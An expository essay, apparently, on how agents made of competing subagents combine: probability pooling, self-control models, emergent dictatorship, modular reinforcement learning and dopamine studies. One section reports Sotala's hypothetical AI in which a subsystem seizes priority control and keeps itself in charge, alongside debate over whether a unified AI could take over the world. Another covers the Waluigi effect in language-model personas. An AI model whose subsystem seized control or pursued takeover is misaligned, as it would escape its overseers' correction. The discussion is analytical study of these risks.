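A part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the whole's distribution than under its own. When there are only two possible outcomes and two parts have different distributions, one can gain only if the other loses. Suppose one part gives the first outcome a probability of 60% and the other gives it 90%. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 79%. Each part gains when the pool raises the probability of the outcome that part considers likelier, so the first part gains and the second loses. If they instead start at 30% and 80%, they favour different outcomes,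 and both lose because the pool gives the first outcome about 57%.

Lee and colleagues prove that any number of parts can all gain when there are three or more outcomes. Their construction uses parts that agree on one very likely outcome and disagree about the unlikely ones. The table shows two pairs of parts choosing a meal, with equal weights in each pair.

| Distribution | Soup | Salad | Curry | Expected utility of each part |
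|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Part B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Pool of A and B | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
| Part C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.898 |
| Part D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.898 |
| Pool of C and D | 0.634 | 0.183 | 0.183 | −0.966 |

A's utilities are the natural logarithms of its probabilities: −0.11 for soup, −2.53 for salad and −3.91 for curry. Under the pool, A gets curry twice as often as it would alone but salad only half as often, so it gets soup more often. A gains slightly more utility from the extra soup than it loses from the extra curry. B gains in the same way.

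C minds salad much less, because its utilities are −0.51 for soup, −1.20 for salad and −2.30 for curry. For C, a little more soup doesn't make up for nearly twice as much curry. C and D both lose however they divide the weight between them. Lee and colleagues prove that incompatible groups like this exist for any number of parts. Even A and B don't both gain if either has more than about 64% of the weight.

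Linear pooling cannot benefit any part without harming another, however many outcomes there are. When A and B are pooled linearly, soup has probability 0.90 and the other meals 0.05 each, and both parts' expected utility falls from −0.375 to −0.417. In general, a mixture of distributions is less predictable than its components are on average. Pooling therefore lowers the parts' average utility, weighted by influence, so at least one part must lose.

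A coalition can also benefit every member while harming a smaller part within one of them, which may leave that member with an internal conflict about belonging. Suppose A is an equal pool of two smaller parts, one of which gives soup 0.50, salad 0.49 and curry 0.01. That smaller part's expected utility falls from −0.77 when A acts alone to −0.85 when A joins B, because it prefers salad to curry much more strongly than A does.

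### An application to personas

After developers train a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, users sometimes find it easier to bring out the opposite trait. Lee and colleagues apply their model to this effect, known as the Waluigi effect. In their model, if a developer gives more weight to a helpful persona but the system's overall behaviour hardly changes, either a similar component must have lost weight or an opposed one must have gained some.

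The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on the premise that the overall change to the model is small. Developers usually train a model to change its behaviour, and if they allow a large enough change, no opposed persona has to grow. Lee and colleagues also prove that deliberately bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the good one, for the same small amount of overall change. This is a mathematical result about small changes, so developers would still need to test the method before they had a reason to adopt it.

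### Whether log-probability measures welfare

The theorems depend heavily on treating log-probability as a part's utility. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of a storm is not better off if the storm becomes certain. The assumption is more reasonable for a part that predicts its own actions, since it can make those predictions come true. But training rewards the whole network for predicting text, which doesn't show that each part has the goal of making its own predictions come true.

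The result for two outcomes does not hold if the parts' utilities are separate from their probabilities, a case that Lee and colleagues also consider. In one of their examples, each of two parts is nearly certain to produce the outcome that the other wants. An equal pool produces each outcome half the time, so both parts do better than they would alone.

The measure also implies, strangely, that A would not choose its own distribution if it could choose any. If the whole served soup every night, A's expected utility would be −0.105, far better than the −0.360 it gets from the pool. A gains from joining B mostly because the pool is more likely to serve soup, which they both prefer, but A could have gained more by serving soup more often on its own.

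The size of the utilities matters too, although their scale is normally arbitrary. If we triple all of C's and D's utilities and convert the results back into probabilities, C gives soup 0.885, salad 0.111 and curry 0.004, and D gives the same values with salad and curry swapped. Pooling now raises each part's expected utility from −0.374 to −0.293. Lee and colleagues could reply that the new C and D are different parts from the old ones, because they act less randomly when alone. In that case, whether a coalition suits its members depends on how randomly they would act without it, as well as on what they want.

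### Whether the parts are really there

We can't use the model to determine whether a system contains subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of as many different parts as we like. A fair coin, for example, has no such parts inside it, but its distribution is an equal pool of one part that gives heads 90% and another that gives tails 90%. It is also an equal pool of one that gives heads 70% and another that gives tails 70%, or of all four parts together.

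Requiring every part to gain rules out the coin but doesn't solve the problem. A wheel that stops on soup 91.8% of the time, and on salad and curry 4.1% each, has the same distribution as the pool of A and B, so it passes the stricter test. Any wheel with nearly the same odds also passes, because every part still gains after a small enough change to the whole's distribution.

Lee and colleagues accept that the parts in their model need not match any circuit or persona in a trained network. Their theorems limit how such parts could combine if a network had them. Showing that a network has such parts would require evidence from its internals or behaviour, such as a component that works around obstacles as a subagent would.

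## When one part takes control of the whole

A coalition has to keep settling its members' disputes. If one member decides everything, the disputes stop mattering, but whether the whole then acts coherently depends on how that member holds power.

A designer can give one part permanent authority, as when an engineer writes a program in which only a single planning routine can choose actions. A part can also win power and keep it. In *The Self*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (2005) suggests that this might happen between the two halves of the brain. He proposes that a child's halves start with similar machinery, and that one process in each pair later takes control of both, because many lower-level processes would otherwise have to serve two masters. Finally, a part may just be the strongest at the moment, as a dieter's wish to lose weight is in the morning and the wish for ice cream is in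 the evening.

An agent is consistent over time if one part controls it permanently and that part's own preferences are consistent. Consistency isn't guaranteed when control passes to whichever part is strongest at the moment, because each new winner can undo what the last one did. A dieter may be controlled by a single part at every moment and still throw ice cream away, then buy more when a different part takes over.

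Minsky's picture of the mind relies heavily on one part briefly taking control. *The Society of Mind* (Muco, 2015) presents his principle of noncompromise, which says that the longer a part's subordinates conflict, the weaker that part becomes relative to its rivals. If the part that promotes exercise doesn't resolve a conflict between running and swimming, hunger or tiredness will take over. This keeps the mind from getting stuck, but it makes behaviour less steady.

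### A planner who pays for restraint

In Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 economic model, a permanent planner has limited control over a doer. The planner cares about the person's whole lifetime, while the doer cares only about the present. Unlike Ainslie's successive selves, they exist at the same time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes the planner as a principal trying to control an agent with different aims, like an employer with an employee. The planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which is unpleasant, or impose rules that limit the doer's choices.

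Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, gives the model specific formulas. In a simple case, the doer's utility in one period is

Z = ln(c) − φ(m − c)²

Here c is the amount spent, m is the most the doer could spend from the money within reach, and φ measures how hard restraint is. The logarithm means that each extra dollar brings less pleasure than the one before. Because of the square, holding back $20 is four times as unpleasant as holding back $10. The planner maximises a weighted sum over all periods:

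U = λ₁Z₁ + λ₂Z₂ + … + λₜZₜ

where each λ is the weight the planner gives to that period.

Rules help by keeping m small. Someone who treats their savings as untouchable is tempted only by this month's pay. This may explain why people keep money in a savings account while paying much higher interest on a credit card. If they used the savings to pay off the card, they might run up the debt again and have no savings left.

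The planner-doer model also predicts that a compulsory pension will raise total saving, because the contributions require no willpower. A 2014 study by Raj Chetty and colleagues supports this prediction, but the result would be the same if people never adjusted their other saving.

### The dual self

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, treat self-control as a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, one for each period. Both kinds of self enjoy the same things today, but a short-run self ignores the future. In each period, the long-run self first decides how far to change the short-run self's preferences, at a cost to both of them. The short-run self then does whatever it likes best. In the simplest version, the cost is

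C = γ × (utility now of the most tempting option − utility now of the chosen option)

The long-run self maximises the discounted sum of utility minus this cost.

Suppose γ is 1 and the dieter chooses between frozen yoghurt and ice cream. The ice cream is a single scoop on one evening and a large sundae on another. Yoghurt brings a later benefit worth 10 now.

| Choice | Pleasure now | Later benefit | Cost of restraint | Total |
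|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoghurt instead of a scoop | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Scoop | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Yoghurt instead of a sundae | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sundae | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The dieter chooses yoghurt over the scoop but eats the sundae when that is the alternative. If restraint took no effort, yoghurt would be worth 12 and the dieter would choose it both times.

That morning, the short-run self doesn't care what is for dessert in the evening. The long-run self can therefore use almost no willpower to book a restaurant that serves only yoghurt, and get the full 12. That is more than the 8 from refusing a scoop, so the dieter would give something up to avoid a temptation they would have resisted anyway.

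People don't always give in to a larger temptation, because the benefit of resisting may grow too. Fudenberg and Levine imagine someone who decides at the bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. If this person has $300 in their pocket, $300,000 in wealth and a γ of 0.05, they will spend all of a windfall of up to $15 but save part of a larger one. The first few extra dollars buy nearly as much pleasure as the planned spending, so saving them isn't worth the effort. Each further dollar brings less pleasure, so saving eventually becomes the better choice.

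### How coherent the dual self is

Fudenberg and Levine prove that their game has the same solution as a problem with a single decision maker. At the table, the dieter above acts like someone who counts tonight's pleasure twice. For that person, yoghurt scores 14, a scoop 12 and a sundae 20, so they make the same choices as the dieter.

Saving works similarly. Consider a person with no income except the return on their wealth, whose pleasure from spending is logarithmic. They will save a constant fraction of their wealth in each period:

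s = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

If δ is 0.9 and γ is 1, they save about 82%. Without a cost of restraint, they would save 90%. An observer who saw only the 82% could take them for a slightly less patient person with no inner conflict. The conflict becomes visible if they can lock money away before they are able to spend it, because they will then save the full 90%.

So far, the ruler's costs have not made the dieter's choices at the table inconsistent. But Fudenberg and Levine think that resisting a strong temptation may be disproportionately hard, partly because people give in more easily when their minds are busy with something else. Suppose the cost is the square of the difference in pleasure, divided by 8, and the dieter has these snacks to choose from:

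| Snack | Pleasure now | Later benefit | Total if there is no cake | Total if there is cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Biscuit | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Cake | 8 | 0 | | 8 |

The dieter chooses fruit over a biscuit, but switches to the biscuit when cake is also on offer. No fixed ranking of the three snacks produces both choices, although the long-run self's goal never changes. An agent can therefore behave inconsistently even when the part in control has consistent aims, if keeping control takes effort.

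The mathematics also doesn't show that a person contains two selves. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer derived a similar formula from axioms about one person who sometimes prefers to have fewer options. Fudenberg and Levine find the language of two selves suggestive, but accept that their model could equally describe one self made up of two interacting systems.

### Where the ruler gets its authority

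Ainslie objects that such models assume a ruling self that they ought to explain. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-run self sets the short-run self's preferences, but it is unclear what stops the short-run self from taking control of them. Ainslie argues that this puts a self within the self and leaves its strength unexplained. He holds that personal rules need no such inner ruler.

Ainslie also thinks the division into planner and doer is too rigid. Someone who wants good long-term relationships may have to restrain a wish for revenge on a rival. But the wish for revenge also has to restrain shorter-range urges, such as striking too soon or panicking halfway through. That makes it a doer relative to the longer-range interest and a planner relative to the shorter-range urges. It couldn't be both if the two roles needed different abilities or different parts of the brain.

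His third complaint is that, in the formula, refusing the same sundae for the same yoghurt always takes the same effort. But recovering alcoholics find it easier to refuse a drink as they become more confident that they won't lapse, even if the drink is just as attractive. Fudenberg and Levine could let γ fall as confidence rises, but they would then need a theory of confidence. Ainslie's account of personal rules tries to provide one.

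Models of this kind can make useful predictions about saving or dessert without explaining where the long-run self comes from. But the omission is serious for the question of how competing parts become coherent, because the models start with one part that is already coherent and in charge.

### How equals can end up with a dictator

Power can also concentrate without anyone seizing it. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study a group that must repeatedly make joint decisions, such as the members of a monetary union. Each time, every member privately learns which decision it prefers. The members can't pay each other, but they can agree at the outset on a contract that determines how they will decide.

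Suppose the dieter's diet and taste parts choose the size of dinner every evening, on a scale from 0 to 1, by averaging their requests. Tonight the taste part wants 0.8 and expects the diet part to ask for 0.5. If the taste part asks for 0.8, dinner will be 0.65. If it asks for 1, dinner will be 0.75, which is closer to what it wants. The diet part has the same reason to ask for less than it wants.

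If the parts cared only about tonight, the contract could discourage exaggeration only by making dinner depend less on what they asked for. If they also care about later dinners, a better option is to let an extreme request count for more tonight but reduce that part's influence over future dinners. Because exaggerating now means losing influence later, each part will do it only when it feels strongly. This helps both parts, because each gets its way more often when dinner matters most to it.

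But influence now has to shift as the parts make their requests. If the taste part has strong wishes for several evenings in a row, it keeps giving up future influence to the diet part. Carrasco and Fuchs prove that, under the best possible contract, one member eventually decides everything. Influence must keep shifting while both members have some, because otherwise they could exaggerate their wishes without losing any. Once one member has all the influence, it has no reason to exaggerate and the other has none left to give up, so the shifting stops.

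The members in this model start out identical, and influence shifts over time to the member that happens to make more moderate requests, so chance determines which of them becomes the dictator. Jackson and Yariv's dictator has to be in charge from the beginning. Critch's robot also shifts influence over time, but towards the owner who predicted better.

Carrasco and Fuchs also show that very patient members can get almost as much from the contract as if everyone were honest. Small changes in future influence are then enough to deter exaggeration, which presumably delays the dictatorship. The problem doesn't arise with a huge number of members, because no single request affects the decision.

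The result depends on members being able to hide what they want and on the contract still binding those who have lost all their influence. It is therefore more relevant to software modules that can't inspect each other or change the rules they run under than to the dieter's parts, which could take back any influence they had bargained away.

### Minsky on bidding for control

Parts can compete anew for each decision instead of trading influence under a lasting contract. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes Eric Baum's Hayek machine, a learning program in which a market of simple agents selects which one acts next. The price of using an agent comes to reflect how much reward the whole machine can expect from it. *Economy of Minds* extends the idea to agents that share one language model but have different prompts. At each step, the highest bidder among the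 agents whose conditions are met takes control. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, John (2026) writes that the agents earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute.

The winner in such a market changes constantly, but the whole can still pursue one goal if every bid tracks the same outside reward, because the agents' earnings then give them a common aim. This is an exception to the rule that behaviour is unsteady when each part dominates only briefly.

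Minsky (2005), in *Thinking*, lists several ways for a mind to choose between competing processes. It could follow the one with the highest priority, the one most strongly aroused or the one with the most specific advice, or it could let them all compete in a "marketplace". He warns that these methods work in simple cases but fail in more complex ones. A mind then needs higher-level processes, which he calls critics, to detect a problem such as a series of failures and change how the mind chooses.

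He also asks what prevents any part of a mind from seizing control of all the rest. He answers that this must have happened to many people in the past, but they were not versatile enough to pass on their genes. Someone whose other goals could completely override hunger and pain would soon die. If this is right, evolution has given people some protection against internal takeovers, and a machine with a different history would need another source of protection.

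Minsky discusses a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot. Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort documents, he might spend a whole day carefully reading one of them. Damasio thought Elliot's lack of emotion might have impaired his decisions. Minsky suggests instead that Elliot had lost some of his critics, or their connections, and so could no longer switch to another way of thinking. The case doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that a process can keep control long after it has stopped being useful, without having to outcompete another process.

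### Sotala's dilemma

Kaj Sotala, who writes about minds as collections of subagents, describes a similar failure in an imagined AI. The AI's system for allocating priority has put a nanotechnology subsystem in control, and this subsystem keeps working on theoretical details that no longer help the AI's plans. The other subsystems may detect this, but they can't correct it unless they can influence how the AI allocates priority. That influence would give each of them a reason to take over the allocation system and keep itself in charge, even after its own contributions have stopped mattering. Sotala cites Minsky's discussion of agents that bid against each other as a version of this problem.

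A market partly solves this problem. Its agents can influence who acts only by spending money they have earned, so an agent that keeps bidding for useless work should eventually run out. But something still has to decide what counts as useful and pay for it. If the agents can influence these payments, they have a reason to take control of them instead. Preventing that influence also prevents the agents from correcting a payment rule that rewards the wrong work.

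Sotala doubts that anyone could calculate the right priorities in advance. Hunger, tiredness and fear shift the balance between a person's subagents, and how well a given balance works depends on the person's surroundings. For example, an obsession with programming can lead to a career, while an equally strong obsession with something unpaid can ruin a person's life. He thinks developers would have to find good settings largely by trial and error, and that simulations would help only as far as they resembled the real world.

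Sotala was responding to the suggestion that any sufficiently complex AI would be too divided to pursue one goal, and therefore less likely to take over the world. He thinks the first superintelligent AI may well fail for this reason. But he notes that people and organisations act largely as if they had unified goals. He expects that AI can become far more unified than people, and that one developer will eventually succeed if many keep trying. A critic replied that an AI is dangerous if it pursues a bad goal more competently than humans do, whether or not it maximises anything. Sotala agreed that internal conflict wouldn't remove the risk, and said the original argument was about scenarios in which a single AI takes over.

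### Whether training would leave one part in charge

One commenter on Sotala's post agreed that a powerful AI would probably start with many subagents, but suggested that enough training might make them cohere. The subagent with the most stable goals could win out, especially under strong evolutionary pressure.

Sotala replied that training might remove outright contradictions between the subagents' goals or world models, but he saw no realistic way for a mind to stop having subagents. A subsystem for designing nanotechnology and one for social reasoning may overlap, but he expects each to work better if it is specialised. There are also physical limits on how much information can come together in one place. According to one hypothesis, people take time over unfamiliar decisions because different memory networks must take turns sending evidence through a few narrow channels. Sotala counts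 each of these networks as a subagent with its own perspective.

Another commenter suggested that subagents could overcome these limits by running internal prediction markets, like those Ngo favours. Sotala accepted that something like this might happen, and mentioned theories in which the parts of the brain that have predicted best gain more influence. Even if such a market worked well, though, the mind would still have subagents.

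The first commenter then questioned whether specialised parts need goals at all. A mind could have one part that holds the goal and controls all the others as tools. This central planner would check whether the goal had been met, work out a strategy, and break it into tasks small enough that the other parts would need little long-term planning. The commenter conceded that such a mind might be less capable than one with more independent parts, but thought it might pursue a stable goal more consistently.

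The physical limits Sotala describes are a good argument for having many specialised processes, but a weaker one for giving each process its own goal. Ngo's case for several ways of thinking has the same weakness. But the central planner also faces a practical difficulty. The larger and more open-ended the tasks it hands out, the more its tools have to plan and work around obstacles themselves, and the more they resemble subagents. If it keeps the tasks small, it has to do most of the thinking itself.

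The suggestion that the most stable subagent would win is also incomplete. Training rewards what the whole system does, so it will favour a part with stable goals only if that stability improves the results or if the part can influence the training. A part that changed its aims whenever the reward changed might do just as well.

### What a ruler gains and loses

Dominance removes several obstacles to coherence that other routes face. The parts don't have to agree about the facts or be equally patient, because only the dominant part's beliefs and patience count. They also don't have to negotiate or have a contract enforced between them. If the dominant part's preferences are consistent, and its control is complete and uses no resources, the whole behaves consistently too.

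When one part is in charge, the others may lose almost everything they want, even if a small concession would have satisfied them. A diet part that rules alone will serve salad every night, although yoghurt would give the taste part most of what it wants. When nothing can overrule the part in charge, it can also lose information, because the parts that notice its mistakes can help only if it listens. And if the other parts still have goals, it may have to keep spending effort to restrain them, as the long-run self does.

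The reasoning about consistency applies equally to every part, so we can't use it to predict which one will take control. A designer might choose the part, or it might gain control through a run of moderate requests or because training happened not to disturb its goals. If the taste part took permanent control of the dieter, the dieter would stop planning to lose weight and would eat ice cream every evening, without ever changing their mind.

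## Experiments with learning agents made of modules

Researchers can build agents from parts with different goals and watch how the agents behave as they learn. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. For each situation, or state, the program estimates the Q-value of every action, which is the total reward it can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the discount factor, which sets how much less, is 0.9, and the program estimates an action's Q-value at 4. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 5. The action now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The program raises its estimate by some fraction of the difference of 1.5, which is called the prediction error.

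In a modular agent, each module learns Q-values for its own reward, and an arbiter uses them to choose one action for the whole.

### Adding up the modules' values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose an arbiter that adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. They think this works better than having each module recommend an action, and the dieter's parts illustrate one reason. If each part could only name its favourite meal, the arbiter would have to choose between salad and ice cream. With their ratings of every meal, it can choose yoghurt, which has the highest total, 1.3, although neither part likes it best.

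A Q-value estimates all the reward that follows an action, so it depends on what the agent does next. In a learning algorithm called Sarsa, a module updates its values using the action that the whole agent takes next. In Q-learning, it uses whichever next action would be best for its own reward. This makes sense for a program that chooses its own actions, but an agent made of modules often won't take the action that is best for a particular module. Russell and Zimdars show that Sarsa modules lead the agent to the behaviour with the highest total reward, while Q-learning modules can lead it to worse behaviour.

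### An agent that never leaves the hub

Suppose an agent stands at a hub with three arms, and each arm has a goal worth 1, two steps from the hub. Each of the agent's three modules is rewarded for reaching a different goal. The agent can stay still or move one step. A reward from the next action counts in full, a reward from the action after that counts for 0.9, and so on. The modules use Q-learning, so each one values an action as if the agent will head straight for that module's goal afterwards.

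| Action at the hub | Module whose arm the agent enters | Each other module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Move down one arm | 0.9 | 0.729 | 2.358 |

If the agent stays for one step, all three modules expect their reward from the third action, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to each. If the agent enters an arm, that arm's module expects its reward from the second action. The other two expect theirs from the fourth, because the agent has to come back to the hub first.

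Staying therefore scores higher, at 2.43 against 2.358. Staying changes nothing, so the agent stays at every step and never reaches any of the goals.

To earn 2.43, the agent would have to walk down all three arms at once. The best it can do is visit them in turn and collect the rewards with its second, sixth and tenth actions, for a total of 0.9 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. If the modules learned from what the whole agent was going to do, their values would add up to 1.88 for moving and 1.69 for waiting a step first, so the agent would move.

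Standing still is a dominated strategy, because every module gets nothing from it and would get something from the tour. The agent stands still even though its arbiter maximises a sum at every step. The weighted sums in Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems avoid this problem because they add up what the parts would get from the same plan, whereas the arbiter at the hub adds numbers that each refer to a different plan.

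*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) works through an equivalent case in which an agent surrounded by three pieces of fruit walks into a wall forever. The paper calls such a state an attractor. It resembles the old puzzle of the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey could save itself by choosing at random, but a random step into an arm wouldn't free the agent at the hub. It would turn back, because returning to the hub scores 2.43 and going on to the goal scores only 2.31.

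Making the agent less patient helps, because it gets stuck at the hub only if the discount factor is above 0.5. With a factor of 0.4, moving scores 0.528 and staying scores 0.48. Laroche and colleagues also prove that attractors can't occur if every action is at least as good for every module as wasting a turn. This can be true when an agent divides its time between separate jobs, because working on one job only delays the others, but it isn't true of moving around, where a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

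### Letting modules predict the arbiter

Laroche and colleagues compare Q-learning with two other ways for a module to treat later actions. One is to assume they are all equally likely. This never creates an attractor, but it makes the agent too cautious. For example, it would avoid crossing a bridge, because random steps on a bridge could easily end in a fall.

Alternatively, each module can predict what the arbiter will choose. Laroche and colleagues prove that this leads to the best joint behaviour if every module has access to the full state. All the modules then assume the same next action, the one with the highest total value. The sum of their values therefore equals the current reward plus the discounted total for that action. A single learner would solve the same equation if its reward were the sum of theirs. The guarantee no longer holds when modules have access to only part of the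 state, because they can't predict the arbiter exactly.

The researchers tested these methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. Pac-Boy moves around a maze with 76 positions, earning 1 point for each piece of fruit and losing 10 for touching either of two ghosts. The game has about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many to learn one by one. The researchers therefore gave each possible fruit location its own module, whose only inputs were Pac-Boy's position and whether the fruit at that location was still there.

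With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-learning modules sent Pac-Boy to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close. They played almost perfectly with a factor of 0.4. Modules that predicted the arbiter did nearly as well with a factor of 0.9, although they sometimes struggled to collect the last few pieces of fruit. A standard single learner with a neural network scored far below the maximum.

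The drawback of the low discount factor is that value falls quickly with distance. At 0.4, moving a piece of fruit five steps further away reduces its value to 1% of what it was, compared with 59% at 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the modules with the low discount factor could no longer detect distant fruit. The modules that predicted the arbiter did better, even when the noise in their rewards had 100 times the variance.

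Q-learning modules can still be worth using, because their values are easier to learn. In a smaller fruit-collecting game, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 example positions. A network that perfectly learned the value of the best complete route would have beaten one that perfectly learned the sum of the modules' separate values. But 1,000 examples were too few for either network to learn perfectly, and the one that learned the separate values did better. This advantage disappeared as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors became common.

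### Keeping four needs in balance

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared a modular agent with a single learner. The agents had to keep four internal levels close to a target, as every animal must with water and blood sugar. They moved around a grid on which each of four resources was concentrated in a different place. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It fell by 0.004 with each step and rose according to the amount of the matching resource at the agent's location. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

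Both agents could see the nearby resources and all four levels. The single learner had one neural network, and its reward depended on how much closer the levels came to their targets overall. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for its own level, and an arbiter that added their Q-values. The two agents had the same total number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million.

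A learning agent usually has to take many random actions at first, or it may settle for the first tolerable behaviour it finds. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1% over periods ranging from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better with longer periods, but the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners even with only 1% random actions almost from the start.

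The researchers suggest that each module benefits from exploration driven by the others. When the agent is very short of water, the water module's values dominate the sum and the agent goes looking for water. The food module also learns from the trip, during which the agent may find food that the food module would never have led it to. Once the water level recovers, another need takes over and the agent moves on.

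Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single learner then failed to keep the other three levels steady and did not clearly recover. The modular agent controlled them about as well as before.

The group's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same benefits in various environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents also coped better as the number of needs increased. The study attributes their robustness partly to this built-in exploration and partly to each module having a simpler problem to represent.

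However, the two agents in the 2022 experiment had slightly different goals. Each module's reward was the reduction in the square of its own level's distance from the target. The single learner's reward was the reduction in the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of those distances, which depends mostly on the largest distance. If two levels are 4 and 1 away from their targets, eliminating the smaller error earns its module 1 point but earns the single learner only 0.03.

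This matters even more when one level is stuck at 20, 15 away from its target. Under the same formula, the single learner then earns about 0.002 for correcting an error of 1 in another level. So it may have neglected the other needs because its reward barely depended on them. A different formula could have prevented this without any modules.

The modules also used Q-learning, the method that can trap an agent at the hub. Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single learner best. That is also the highest value at which the agent at the hub doesn't get stuck, so the experiment doesn't show how well adding up Q-values would work for modules with higher discount factors.

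The modular agent's changing priorities do not make it incoherent. It seems to prefer water at one moment and food at the next if we record only where it goes, but when we also record its four internal levels, we can describe it as trying to minimize one fixed function of those levels. Its modules still have separate goals, and, as the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, they compete only when the agent selects an action.

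There is some evidence that people combine goals in a similar way. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* models people following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles. A model with a separate reward and discount factor for each task most closely matched the number of objects people hit, and did better than a model without modules. But the modular model also has more parameters that can be adjusted to fit each person, so its success is only weak evidence for separate modules in the brain.

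### Many learners with different patience

The modules in these experiments have different goals but discount future rewards equally. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built an agent whose parts, called micro-agents, have the same reward but different discount factors between 0 and 1. Each micro-agent estimates the value of each state, and the agent chooses actions by averaging these estimates. Every micro-agent discounts exponentially, but the agent as a whole discounts hyperbolically, as Jackson and Yariv's averages do.

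This holds over a long wait only if the micro-agents keep their estimates separate. Suppose a wait consists of several one-step stages, and the agent learns the value of each stage from the value of the next. The table shows what a reward of 1 is worth at the start of the wait if the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Steps of waiting | Separate estimates | Shared estimates |
|---|---|---|
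| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

With separate estimates, the most patient micro-agents still value the reward highly ten steps in advance, which keeps the average up. With shared estimates, all the micro-agents update the same number at each stage. On average their updates halve it each time, and the patient ones have no separate estimates that could stay high. The agent as a whole then behaves like a single exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5.

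Sharing estimates therefore removes the preference reversals, but only while the agent divides the wait into equal steps. If it treats the ten steps as one long stage, the averaging happens once and the reward is worth 0.09 again. The same reward after the same wait can have two very different values, depending on how the agent represents the wait. Kurth-Nelson and Redish thought it was still unclear whether animals show such a difference, and suggested testing this by joining several delays.

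### Evidence from dopamine neurons

Midbrain dopamine neurons respond to rewards, and to cues that predict them, much as a prediction error does. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) asked whether these neurons differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. They trained eight mice to associate each of four odours with water that arrived after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds), and measured how strongly 50 dopamine neurons responded to each odour.

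Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour that predicted the shortest delay, while others responded almost as much to longer ones. An exponential curve fit the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 3.75 seconds away keeps about 2% of its value for a neuron one standard deviation below the average, and about 38% for a neuron one standard deviation above.

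The researchers also recorded neurons while mice watched a virtual corridor move past on the way to a reward. Across the 43 neurons they recorded in both tasks, the discount factors they estimated from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. A neuron's discount factor therefore seems to be partly a lasting property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* describes similar differences in rats between regions of the striatum, an area that receives dopamine signals.

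Learning at several timescales lets an agent distinguish rewards that a single learner would value equally. A learner with a discount factor of 0.5 values both a reward of 10 one step away and a reward of 20 two steps away at 5. A second learner with a factor of 0.9 values them at 9 and 16.2. Masset and colleagues show that an artificial agent can use a set of values like this to work out both the size of a reward and when it will arrive. The agent can then apply any discount curve, so it doesn't have to discount hyperbolically, although it will if it takes a simple average of evenly spread learners.

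The mouse experiments don't show whether the brain takes such an average. The neurons' discount factors were unrelated to the mice's discounting, which the researchers measured by how fast the mice licked in anticipation of water. Two models also fitted the corridor data about equally well, one in which the neurons share a single set of values and one in which each neuron contributes to a separate set. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulations suggest that this difference could determine whether the whole animal discounts exponentially or hyperbolically over a series of steps.

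These findings fit neither a single discount rate nor a simple division into a patient system and an impatient one. They also don't mean that each neuron is a subagent, because a dopamine neuron with a low discount factor doesn't look for another route to an early reward when the first is blocked.

### When training produces one objective

If an agent's modules learn from the whole agent's actions and the arbiter's weights stay fixed, the agent pursues one objective, the weighted sum of the modules' rewards. The agent therefore behaves coherently even though its modules remain separate and none of them has that objective. The owners of Critch and Russell's robot have a reason to exaggerate, but training corrects exaggeration in the modules. It moves each module's Q-values towards the rewards that follow, so an inflated value causes a prediction error and shrinks.

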